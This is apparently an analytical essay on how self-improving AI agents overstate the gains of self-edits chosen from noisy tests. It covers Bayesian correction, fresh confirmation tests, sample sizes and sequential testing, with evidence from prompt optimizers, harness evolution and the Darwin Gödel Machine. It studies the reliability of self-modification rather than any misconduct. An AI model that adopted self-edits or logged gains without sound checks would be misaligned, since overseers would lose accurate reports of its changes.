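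The agent still needs to know the density of scores at the winner's score, and few candidates score that high. *Post-selection point and interval estimation of signal sizes in Gaussian samples* (2014) cites this difficulty in the tails as a problem for two such methods. With noise of 5 points, an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimate by 2.5 points, which is more than the spread of true effects in the example.

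The agent must also decide which past edits to base its prior on. In Hu and Tang's nine settings, with 16 tasks, between 1 and 51% of the winner's measured advantage was real, so a prior from one setting could be badly wrong in another. The prior can also change within a run. When models rewrote a one-sentence instruction for sorting questions, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites were improvements, but most later ones did harm. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends the formula so that the correction can depend on known features of each case. An agent could then correct the scores of new tools and wording changes differently, if it had tried enough of both.

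### When the prior is wrong

The zero-disappointment result holds only if the agent's prior matches the actual distribution of true effects. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people's priors will generally be too wide because they reflect ignorance, and that part of the bias then remains. Suppose an agent assumes that true effects have a spread of 5 points when the actual spread is 1. The best-scoring of 100 edits has an average measured gain of 12.8 points, which the agent corrects to 6.4, but the average true gain is 0.5.

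A prior that is too narrow makes the agent miss real breakthroughs, especially among kinds of change it has never tried. Suppose it has only ever reworded its instructions, where the true effects have a spread of 1 point, and it now tests a new training method that scores +15. Using the old prior, it would estimate the method's true gain at 0.6 points. If the effects of new training methods have a spread of 10 points, the estimate should be 12. If the agent has also learned that its edits lower performance by 3 points on average, it will reject the method at any realistic score.

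A prior from an easier period has the opposite effect. If early edits gained 5 points on average with a spread of 5, the acceptance threshold is −5. Once the average edit loses 3 points with a spread of 1, an agent that still uses this threshold will accept about 65% of the edits it proposes, nearly all of them harmful.

An AI that changes itself has a further difficulty, because its prior comes from the mind it means to alter. A blind spot that leads it to propose a bad edit may also lead it to expect the edit to work. In the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader hopes that a superintelligence would have less trouble with this than people do. Another expects it to have about as much, arguing that the world is always more complex than any model of it and that a mind can't fully model itself.

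This objection is strong against a prior based on introspection. It is weaker against a prior that the agent estimates from held-out results of past edits, since the agent can count how many worked without understanding itself. But if an upgrade changes how the agent writes edits, those results describe its predecessor's edits, and the agent has to relearn the prior.

Bayesians can reply that leaving out the prior doesn't avoid these problems, because every acceptance rule is the best rule for some prior. The keep-if-better rule suits an agent whose average edit has no effect. A significance test at the 5% level requires a gain of about 8.2 points when the noise is 5. That threshold is right if the average edit lowers the score by 0.33 points and the spread is 1, or if it lowers the score by 8.2 points and the spread is 5. An agent that adopts such a rule without stating a prior may be implicitly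 using a bad prior.

Estimating the prior partly from data makes it less arbitrary. When the average effect is uncertain, Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which pulls each estimate towards a mixture of the average expected beforehand and the average of the actual scores. Van Zwet and Gelman propose estimating a default prior from a large collection of similar studies. A wider collection gives a less informative prior, but not necessarily a more diffuse one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian correction for A/B tests, in which companies randomly assign users to different versions of a product. AI developers could build a similar prior by pooling their records of tested upgrades, although it would still be little help in judging unprecedented changes.

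### Deciding without a prior

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) corrects the winner's estimate without a prior. The corrected estimates are median-unbiased (equally likely to be too high or too low), even among only the cases where that option won. In the simplest version, with independent noise, the method takes the runner-up's score as given and finds the true effect for which the winner's actual score would be the median of the scores it could have received that beat the runner-up's.

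The correction is larger when the winner beats the runner-up by less. With noise of 5 points, if the winner scored +7 and the runner-up 0, the corrected estimate is about +6.4. If the runner-up scored +5, the estimate falls to about −0.3, because the winner needed a score above 5 to come first. An agent could use this method to check its log when it distrusts its prior. But the method doesn't account for whether most of the agent's edits do harm, so an edit that wins by a wide margin can get a high estimate even when an agent with a good prior would reject it.

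Under a pessimistic rule, the agent adopts an edit only if a cautious estimate of its effect is positive. One such estimate is the measured gain minus twice the noise, which is −3 for edit A and −1 for edit B, so the agent would keep the incumbent. Cautious estimates are also subject to the curse. The best of 100 useless edits has a measured gain of 12.5 points on average, so its cautious estimate is still +2.5. To keep the chance of accepting any of the 100 below 5%, the agent would have to require a measured gain of about 16 points, and an edit with a true gain of 5 points would pass only about 1% of the time.

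The agent could also adopt an edit only if its posterior mean is positive under each of several plausible priors. The most pessimistic prior then sets the threshold. If the agent includes the prior with an average effect of −3 and a spread of 1, the threshold is 75 points and the agent will never change anything.

Pessimism makes more sense if the agent can't undo the change. Suppose an edit has a 99% chance of gaining half a point and otherwise loses 40 points. Its average effect is slightly positive, so an agent that chooses by posterior mean would adopt it. That is a reasonable bet if the agent can restore the old version as soon as something goes wrong, but a poor one if the failure could also break the code that restores the old version.

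## How much extra testing corrects it?

A second test on fresh tasks removes the overstatement in the winner's score, however many candidates the agent compared. In the running example, a hundred more tasks give an unbiased estimate. Finding an edit that is actually better takes far more tasks, because most edits bring small gains, and confirming a gain of 2 points takes about 3,900. An agent with a fixed number of test tasks therefore has to choose between testing many edits lightly and testing a few thoroughly.

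### A fresh test of the winner

Suppose the agent has scored 100 edits and one scores 12 points higher than the current version. The agent freezes that edit, then draws new tasks and runs both versions on them. Because these tasks were held out from the selection, the error in the new comparison averages zero whether the edit beat 10 rivals or 10,000, so the amount of extra testing needed does not depend on how many edits the agent searched.

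In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) build a procedure for self-improving systems around this step. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, and their version replaces the proof with a statistical test. The agent may screen candidates however it likes, but it must commit to the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the tolerated error rate before it sees any results from the confirmation tasks.

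For pass/fail tasks, they use an exact binomial test, which counts only the tasks where the two versions disagree. A useless edit wins 17 or more of 25 disagreements slightly over 5% of the time, and 18 or more about 2% of the time. To keep the false-acceptance rate, the share of useless edits that pass, at or below 5%, the test must require at least 18 wins out of 25, a measured gain of at least 11 points.

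Even a small fresh test prevents a lot of harm. For the agent whose average edit lowers its true score by 3 points, with a true spread of 1 point, the top scorer among 100 edits almost always beats the incumbent, although it is really about 2.5 points worse. If the agent retests that edit on 100 fresh tasks and adopts it only if it beats the incumbent again, it adopts a harmful edit in about 31% of rounds. Requiring the lead to be significant at the 5% level cuts this to about 2% of rounds with 100 fresh tasks, and to about one round in 800 with 3,900.

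Hu and Tang measured how much such a check improves the accuracy of an agent's log. They took loops that had rewritten an instruction using only 16 selection items, then scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items the loops had never used for selection. This took 128 extra runs per loop, a tenth of the loop's nominal budget for scoring candidates. The check removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the root-mean-square error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error comes from having only 64 items and is still as large as a typical gain.

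Fresh tasks remove the bias only if the agent doesn't select on them. If the winner fails and the agent tries the runner-up on the same tasks, then the next edit, it has started a new search and the bias returns. Splitting a small set of tasks in two doesn't help much either. Suppose the agent has 100 tasks and 100 candidate edits. If it chooses an edit on 50 tasks and confirms it on the other 50, instead of using all 100 to choose, the noise in the scores it selects on rises from 5 points to 7.1. If the edits' true gains have a spread of 1 point, the winner's average real gain then falls from 0.49 points to 0.35. Hu and Tang tried a rule of this kind, and over whole runs it did no better than the keep-if-better rule.

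### How many tasks a real gain takes

To confirm a gain, the agent needs a test that a useless edit rarely passes and a good edit usually does. Let v be the variance per task, about 0.25 in the running example, so that n tasks give a noise of √(v/n). A useless edit exceeds 1.645 times the noise in 5% of tests, so the agent sets its threshold there. For an edit with a true gain of Δ to pass 80% of the time, Δ must lie another 0.84 times the noise above the threshold. So Δ has to be about 2.49 × √(v/n), which gives

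n = 6.18 × v/Δ².

The second column of the table applies this formula to one frozen edit. The other columns divide the 5% among 100 or 10,000 candidates, a correction the agent needs if it has no fresh tasks to test the winner on.

| True gain | Tasks for one frozen edit | Tasks each, corrected for 100 edits | Tasks each, corrected for 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 430 | 690 |
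| 5 points | 620 | 1,700 | 2,800 |
| 2 points | 3,900 | 10,700 | 17,300 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | 42,700 | 69,100 |
| 0.5 points | 62,000 | 171,000 | 276,000 |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it. The last row matters because when the true spread is 1 and the agent uses 100 tasks to pick the best of 100 edits, the chosen edit gains only about half a point on average. The agent can learn from about a hundred more tasks that its apparent 12-point gain was mostly luck, but it would need 62,000 to show that the remaining half-point is real.

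Few agents have that many tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks widely used for coding agents, has 500. At 25% disagreement, running each task once can confirm a gain of about 5.6 points. Repeating the tasks averages out the variation between runs, but Wu and colleagues point out that repeated draws from a fixed pool of tasks support conclusions only about that pool.

Edits that change fewer results take fewer tasks to test. If the two versions disagree on only 4% of tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 620 tasks instead of 3,900, but the agent has to know roughly how often they disagree. Wu and colleagues also give a sample size that works without that knowledge, assuming only that each task's difference in score lies between −1 and 1. For a 2-point gain, it is about 45,000 tasks, nearly twelve times the 3,900.

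### Testing every candidate more

An agent could instead try to make the first round of scores more reliable by running every candidate on more tasks. If all the edits are equally good, the overstatement is κ(K) × √(v/n). To keep it at 2 points as K increases, n must grow in proportion to κ(K)², which is roughly proportional to the logarithm of K. This requires about 1,500 tasks per edit when choosing among 10 edits and about 9,300 per edit when choosing among 10,000.

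A multiplicity correction raises the threshold for accepting an edit without changing the scores. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of candidates. With 10,000 edits and a tolerated rate of 5%, each edit may pass by luck only once in 200,000 tests. The extra testing this requires also grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The chance that a normal error exceeds z times the noise falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so making that chance K times smaller adds roughly 2 ln K to z². For 10,000 candidates, z rises from 1.645 to 4.42, and the number of tasks needed to confirm a given gain rises about 4.5 times.

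With either remedy, the agent still has to test every candidate. The table shows the total number of candidate runs. The second column is for an agent that tests each edit on 100 tasks and then tests the winner on 3,900 new ones. The third shows the runs needed to keep the overstatement at 2 points, and the last shows the runs needed to give each edit with a true gain of 2 points an 80% chance of passing a corrected test.

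| Search breadth K | Light tests, then a fresh test of the winner | Larger test for every edit | Corrected test for every edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,900 | 15,000 | 73,000 |
| 100 | 13,900 | 390,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 103,900 | 6.6 million | 14 million |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 93 million | 173 million |

If the agent raises the threshold without adding tasks, almost nothing passes. With 25 disagreements in 100 tasks, the best of 10,000 edits has to win 24 of them, a measured gain of 23 points. If an edit that really gains 2 points ever passed, its logged gain would be more than ten times too large. So the correction limits how often useless edits get through, but on a small test it overstates the gains of the surviving edits even more.

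The correction makes more sense when the agent wants to adopt several edits from the same round, because each adoption is another chance to be wrong. Wu and colleagues require either a separate error allowance for each confirmed candidate or a joint test that covers them all. If many of the edits are nearly identical, dividing the error allowance by the total number of edits is safe but too strict.

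### Many light tests or a few thorough ones?

Lightly testing many edits misses the best edit most of the time, so the method that removes the bias with the fewest runs is a poor guide to how the agent should use the rest of its budget. Suppose the agent has a budget of about 104,000 candidate runs. It could test 1,000 edits on 100 tasks each and confirm the winner on 4,000 more, or it could test 26 edits on 4,000 tasks each. Either way, it also runs the incumbent on about 4,000 tasks. If the true effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the wide search's winner has a true gain of about 0.6 points, compared with about 1.55 points for the narrow search's winner.

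The best of the 1,000 edits in the wide search has a true gain of about 3.2 points, but the noise of 5 points is too large for the agent to pick it out. The best of 26 edits gains only about 2 points, but the noise is 0.8 points, so the agent usually picks that edit or one nearly as good. The winner's score in this narrow search still overstates its gain by about 1 point. Testing the winner on another 4,000 fresh tasks would remove that bias and add 4% to the total testing.

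The table shows how the winner's real gain changes with the split. The third column is the case just described, and the fourth assumes a spread of 5 points. In the last column, one edit in 200 gains 15 points and the others have no effect.

| Edits | Tasks each | Spread 1 point | Spread 5 points | Rare breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,400 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| 26 | 4,000 | 1.55 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
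| 100 | 1,040 | 1.4 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| 300 | 347 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.6 | 11.5 | 12.7 |

With a spread of 1 point, the best split is around 30 edits, and anything from 20 to 50 does almost as well. With a spread of 5 points, the edits differ so much that a few hundred tasks are enough to rank them, and the agent should test about 300. It should search even more widely when breakthroughs are possible, although the edits' average effect (0.1 points) and spread (1.1 points) are close to those in the third column, where a narrow search is best. An agent that tests 26 edits has a 12% chance of including a breakthrough. One that tests 1,000 includes about five, and a gain of 15 points stands out from noise of 5 points about 84% of the time. When another edit wins instead, the fresh test nearly always shows that it isn't a breakthrough.

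*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion about companies that test product changes on limited numbers of users. If most of the gains come from typical ideas, a company should run a few large experiments. If they come from rare and unpredictable successes, it should try more ideas, possibly with a smaller sample for each. The heavy tail here is in the true effects, not in the errors.

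The 2018 draft of that work, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues), gives a short argument for where the boundary lies. Suppose the chance of an effect larger than x falls as 1/xᵃ, and a company adopts only ideas that score several standard errors above zero. With n users per idea, it detects effects larger than some multiple of 1/√n. The total value of those effects is proportional to n^((a−1)/2). If a is below 3, the exponent is below one, so doubling the users on one idea less than doubles the value, and the company gains more by using the extra users to test a second idea. If a is above 3, small tests have increasing returns, and the company should concentrate its users on fewer ideas.

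The draft estimates a from about 1,500 experiments, averaging nearly 20 million users each, at Microsoft's search engine Bing. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, a was 1.15, far below the boundary. At that value, doubling the size of a small test adds only about 5% to its value. The draft calculates that Bing could raise its expected gains by about 18% by running 20% more experiments and making each one smaller. But for two measures of long-run engagement, a was around 4, so large experiments remain the better choice there.

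These figures don't carry over directly to an agent choosing self-upgrades. In the Bing model, the company adopts every idea that looks good and adds up their effects, whereas the agent in the running example adopts one winner per round. The last column of the table shows that searching widely is still better with one winner per round if there are rare breakthroughs to find. It is more important, and still uncertain, whether an agent's edits have a heavy tail on the good side. Hu and Tang found the heavy tail on the harmful side, which is no reason to search widely. But they studied rewrites of short instructions, and changes to tools or training methods may behave differently.

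Their experiments with two existing tools compare testing more candidates with testing each candidate more. GEPA rewrites a model's instructions after analyzing its failures, and uses one budget for both writing and testing. After 2,250 test runs on the question-sorting task, it had collected 91 programs when it validated them on 16 items, and 9 when it used 256. The held-out gains were nearly the same, 18.5 and 19.0 points, so the extra search roughly made up for the poorer tests. MIPROv2 writes its set of instructions before searching it, so larger tests don't reduce the number it can choose from. On the same task, it gained 11.4 held-out points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16, but the larger set required sixteen times as much testing.

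An agent that expects most edits to do harm has another reason to avoid very light tests. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, derive the exact value of testing a single idea when true effects are normal. With an average effect μ below zero, a spread s and a reliability h², the expected improvement is

s × [h × φ(|μ|/(s × h)) − (|μ|/s) × Φ(−|μ|/(s × h))],

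where φ and Φ are again the height and the left-hand area of the standard normal curve. Suppose the average edit loses 1 point and the spread is also 1. Perfect knowledge of one edit's effect would be worth 0.083 points, because the agent would adopt the 16% of edits that help. A test on 4,000 tasks is worth 0.038 points, nearly half as much. But a test on 100 tasks is worth practically nothing, since no plausible score could overcome the prior. Up to about 1,250 tasks, each further task adds more value than the one before it.

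The same paper criticizes the conventions behind the figure of 3,900 tasks. The 5% and 80% are not chosen to suit a particular agent, and the formula ignores the cost of testing and what the agent already knows about its edits. In the paper's example, a company can try an idea in up to 1,000 of its branches, and testing in all of them would cost 1% of revenue. The standard formula calls for 890 branches, which loses about 0.5% of revenue. The best number is about 110, which brings an average profit of 0.16% of revenue. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Netflix, likewise objects that significance tests ignore the size of an effect and missed opportunities.

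For the wide search over 1,000 edits, the conventional 5% test reduces the agent's gains. If the agent adopts the winner only when it passes that test on the 4,000 fresh tasks, it adopts one in about 30% of rounds and gains 0.46 points per round. If it adopts the winner whenever the fresh score is positive, it gains about 0.7 points per round. The lenient rule lets through more useless edits, but on average they lower performance by less than the good edits rejected by the strict rule would raise it. If each adoption also had a drawback or risk that the score doesn't capture, the agent would have reason to be stricter.

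### Testing in stages

An agent can test many edits lightly, drop those that do badly, and use the rest of its testing budget on those that remain, so it doesn't have to decide in advance how thoroughly to test each one. Best-arm identification, named after the arms of slot machines, is the statistical term for finding the best of several options with few noisy trials. Two of the instruction-writing tools that Hu and Tang cite, ProTeGi and TRIPLE, treat choosing among their candidates as a problem of this kind.

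Successive halving is a simple method for this problem. The agent splits its budget evenly over several stages and drops the worse half of the candidates after each one, so each survivor gets twice as many tasks in the next stage. With 104,000 runs and 256 edits, the agent would have eight stages of 13,000 runs each. It would test every edit on about 50 tasks, the better half on about 100 more, and the last two on 6,500 more each.

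Testing in two stages already helps. Suppose the agent tests 240 edits on 100 tasks each, keeps the best 20 and tests those on 4,000 fresh tasks each. This also takes 104,000 runs. With a true spread of 1 point, the final winner's true gain is about 1.8 points, compared with 1.55 for the best single-stage split. The first stage is too noisy to find the best edit, but it raises the average quality of the 20 that go on. The winner's second-stage score is still about 0.9 points too high because the agent again picked the best of 20. The winner therefore needs one more fresh test before the agent logs the gain.

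Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested new versions of a coding agent that rewrites its own code in stages. Each run produced 80 new agents. Every new agent first attempted 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which showed whether it could still edit code. Those that could went on to 50 more. Only an agent that solved over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked among the top two so far got another 140. The researchers chose the 40% threshold after seeing how noisy their preliminary runs were. The threshold separates weak agents from strong ones fairly well. An agent that can solve 30% of such tasks in the long run would pass about 4% of the time, and one that can solve half would pass about 92%.

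The final score on 200 tasks includes the 60 on which the agent qualified, so those results, along with any luck that helped it qualify, make up 30% of the score. The first hurdle was harsher on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, where an agent had to solve more than 4 of 10 tasks before it was tested on 50. An agent that can solve half of such tasks would fail this hurdle 38% of the time. However, Zhang and colleagues archived every agent that could still edit code, including those that failed, and each had some chance of becoming the parent of later versions.

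*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar system with two differences in its tests. On the multi-language benchmark, agents that pass the 10-task screen go on to 50 separate tasks, so luck in the screen doesn't affect their score on those 50. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two agents run on the full benchmark. Choosing the better of two adds little bias. If they are equally good and disagree on a quarter of 500 tasks, the winner's score is about 0.9 points too high on average. The opening check discards agents that solve none of 10 tasks, which would remove an agent with a 20% success rate about one time in nine.

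A sequential test lets the agent decide after every task whether to continue. The agent divides the probability of the results so far if the edit gains 2 points by their probability if it gains nothing. It adopts the edit when this ratio reaches 16 and rejects it when the ratio falls to about 0.21. These limits give the same error rates as the fixed test, a 5% chance of adopting a useless edit and a 20% chance of rejecting one that gains 2 points. The sequential test takes an average of about 2,400 tasks if the edit gains 2 points and 1,700 if it is useless, whereas the fixed test always takes 3,900. An edit that lowers the score by 2 points is usually rejected after about 650. The agent can't get the same saving by repeatedly checking an ordinary 5% test and stopping at the first success, because each check gives a useless edit another chance to pass.

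Stockfish's developers use sequential tests to decide which changes to the chess program to accept. Volunteers' computers play the changed program against the current one, and the test compares two hypotheses, one of almost no improvement and one of a small improvement. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the usual values for these as 0 and 2 rating points in Stockfish's fast games, and 0.5 and 2.5 in its slower games. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* tells developers to put new neural networks through both tests, starting with the fast games. The second test uses new games, so it also checks the first result on fresh data. A change with no effect would pass the first test about one time in 20 and both about one time in 1,700.

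Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) lists an accepted adjustment to Stockfish's parameters that passed one test after 78,172 games and another after 44,360, all with long thinking times. In the first test it won 20,207 games and lost 19,894, so its average score was 0.2 percentage points above an even result. In the second test it was 0.34 points above. A coding agent at 25% disagreement would need several hundred thousand tasks to confirm a gain of 0.2 points. Stockfish needs fewer games partly because about half of them are draws, and partly because the test evaluates games in pairs. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, sorting the pairs into five possible outcomes saves a great deal of testing compared with counting wins, draws and losses. The same adjustment seemed to make Stockfish slightly weaker in fast games, so the 120,000 games settled the question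 only for games with long thinking times.

Weaker chess programs need much less testing. The same table lists suggested limits of 0 and 10 rating points for programs outside the top 200, and detecting a difference five times as large takes about 1/25 as many games. An agent that still has large improvements ahead of it could likewise start with short tests and lengthen them as its gains shrink.

DeepMind used a fixed test for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. During training, each new version of its neural network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55%. A new version that was only equally strong would pass about 2% of the time. The test also rejected many small improvements. A network that wins 52% of its games in the long run would pass only about one time in ten, and one that wins 55% would pass about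 half the time. Testing took far fewer games than training, for which the best version played 25,000 games against itself in each iteration.

Its successor, AlphaZero, had no such test. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always generated new games with the latest version (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. AlphaZero also differed in several other ways, so the result doesn't show that dropping the test helped, only that the program could reach a higher level without it. It probably could do so because each update was a small step computed from thousands of positions, and later updates could undo a bad one. An agent that adopts a faulty edit to its own code has no such automatic correction unless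 it keeps testing the edit after adopting it.

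## How large is the overstatement in today's self-improving systems?

The overstatement is largest in systems that choose upgrades based on few tasks. Systems that pick instructions using 16 items overstate their gains by 5 to 27 points on average, which is often more than the real gain. With 256 items, the average overstatement rarely exceeds 4 points. Reported gains are smaller for agents that rewrite their own tools, and in one careful test those gains disappeared on new tasks. Loops that train small language models produce gains far larger than their noise.

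### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement most directly. They had Qwen models, a family of open language models, rewrite their own instructions. The first instruction is a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a fixed selection set and follows the keep-if-better rule. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out items.

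Only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first beat the version in use. Using a stronger model to write the instructions hardly helped. When a model with 14 billion parameters wrote them for one with 1.5 billion, 9 to 20% of rewrites after the first were improvements.

For the main experiment, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run. They ran the loop eight times for each setting and selection-set size. The table shows the average real gain over the starting instruction, measured on the held-out items. It also shows the excess, which is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

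| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 64 | Real gain, 256 | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 64 | Excess, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 18.5 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Sorting questions, 7 billion | 14.0 | 19.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Sorting bank queries, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| School math problems, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | −1.1 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 |

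The excess is 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. It is usually close to the overstatement, but the two can differ because the starting instruction may also have been lucky or unlucky on the same items. On bank queries with 16 items, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6, so the overstatement was 13.1 points. The excess was 13.2.

The columns for 64 items most closely match the running example. If a rewrite's variance per item is 0.15, toward the top of the range that Hu and Tang found, 64 items give noise of 4.8 points, about the same as the agent's 5 points. The excess in those columns is 5 to 12 points. It is largest for the math problems, perhaps partly because the model's long worked answers are unstable. Even with the starting instruction unchanged, results differed between runs on up to 9.8% of these problems.

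Much of the excess arises in the first round. For the edits that the loops accepted in that round, the measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. The bell-curve model of the previous sections, with a prior from earlier runs, gives 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The model agrees with the results only on average. For bank queries with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points for the four accepted edits, while the model gives 7.0.

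The 64-item audit described earlier reduces the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, using a tenth of the loop's testing budget. A 16-item audit reduces the error to 10.7 points, and a 128-item audit reduces it to 4.4. Selecting on more items also makes the log more accurate, but it takes more testing than an audit. Loops with 64 selection items needed four times the testing budget, and their own reports were still off by 9.0 points. A small audit can be less accurate than the loop's own report. When the loop selected on 256 items, its report was off by 4.7 points, while a 64-item audit was off by 6.7.

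### Prompt optimizers

GEPA and MIPROv2, the two existing tools described earlier, search more widely than the simple loop. GEPA returns the program with the best selection-set score from the pool it has built. In these tests, a model with 4 billion parameters did the tasks and one with 27 billion wrote the instructions. The table compares the gain on the selection set with the real gain on the 600 held-out items. The last two rows are for the simple loop, in which the 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own instructions. Hu and Tang increased the number of those runs from four to eight after seeing the first results.

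| System and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, questions | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, bank queries | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, math problems | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA from a strong start, questions | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, bank queries | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, questions | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
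| MIPROv2, bank queries | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Simple loop from a competent start, questions | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Simple loop from a competent start, bank queries | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

About half of GEPA's reported gain on questions was real when it started from one sentence, but almost none was real when it had a strong start, the best program from an earlier run. A 25-point gain on 16 items is only four more correct answers, which was easy to find among the 80 to 114 programs GEPA tested. The strong starts are the better guide to an agent that is already good at its job, because the large, easy gains have already been made.

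Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula for the best of K candidates predicts. Hu and Tang point out that the programs in GEPA's pool were already selected on the same items, so their scores already include some luck. This overstatement affects anyone who uses GEPA and reads the improvement off its own scores. It doesn't affect the gains that GEPA's developers published, since they measured those on separate test sets.

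A larger selection set made the reported gains more accurate, but it did not always lead to a better instruction. In the main experiment, the smaller model's real gain on questions was 10.5 points higher with 256 items than with 16, and the larger model's was 6.4 points higher. The real gain on the math problems was only 1.6 points higher, well within the noise, and on bank queries it did not change. No version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on the math problems, so there may have been little improvement to find there, even with a better test.

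The size of the selection set hardly affected GEPA's real gain on questions, although GEPA tested only three candidates with the 256-item set in these runs. When Hu and Tang let it run four times as long, it gained 21.6 points with 64 items and 18.1 with 256. The first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction were probably so much better than the original that GEPA would have selected one of them with almost any test. In the simple loop, too, the 4-billion model made 90 to 112% of its final gain in the first round, with figures above 100% because later rounds sometimes reduced the gain. MIPROv2 chose among instructions that were closer in quality, and there the larger set doubled the real gain.

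Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied the same problem in benchmark reporting. They tuned eleven open models on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using either random search or DSPy, a toolkit for optimizing programs built on language models. They then scored every surviving configuration on a separate pool of questions and compared ways of reporting the result. On math, the highest score in the pool, which is the figure usually reported, exceeded their reference value by 3.06 points for random search and 1.43 for DSPy. On law, it exceeded the reference by 1.90 and 1.01 points. Their own method, SIREN, which repeatedly splits the pool into one part for choosing and one for scoring, stayed within 0.2 points of the reference on average.

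These figures make the winner's luck look larger than it was. They compare the winner's score with a weighted average over all the surviving configurations, rather than with the winner's true accuracy. The weights are nearly equal, since a configuration that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight. Part of the 3.06 points therefore exists because the winner really is better than the average. Another method in the same comparison gives a better measure of the luck. It picks the best configuration on one half of the questions and scores it on the other half, and its results are 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score in all four cases. That difference is a rough upper limit for the luck, because choosing on half the questions also picks slightly worse winners.

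An overstatement of even a point or so can decide whether tuning seems to have helped. The model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% on math without tuning. After tuning with DSPy at the three largest of four budgets, it scored 19.3% on the reference measure, but the highest score in the pool was 20.8 to 21.4%.

### Agents that rewrite their tools and memory

An agent's harness is everything around the model that helps it act, such as instructions, tools, memory and control code. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that rewrite this harness and keep the version with the best score. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands.

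When a harness evolved on the same 89 tasks used to score it, the average score rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. To see how much of this gain carried over to new tasks, the researchers then evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4, for an average change of 0.0.

The best estimate is that the whole reported gain of about two points was overstatement, but the measurement is imprecise. If two harnesses disagree on a quarter of 34 tasks, a comparison of single runs has a standard error of 8.6 points. Averaging over two runs per model and three models reduces that, but a real gain of a few points could still have gone undetected. The starting harness scored 59.4% with GPT-5.4 mini in one experiment and 56.9% in another, a larger difference than the reported gain. A choice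 based on 10 tasks is also close to random, so a better selection method might have found a better harness.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the same amount of computing would help more if used differently. Without access to the tasks' own checks, letting the model try five times and pick its best attempt raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the evolved harness scored 67.4%. With the checks, five attempts reached 82.0%, but that figure is itself the best of several because the same checks both picked and graded the answer.

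Two sets of games gave a very different result. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the rules of an unfamiliar world, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools during play. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Luck probably doesn't explain the Opus gain, because both versions got credit for their best result and Opus did better with the changing harness in 19 games and worse in 4. On five longer games the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. Each harness was scored on the same game it had adapted to. The agent did play those games better, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the harness would help in others.

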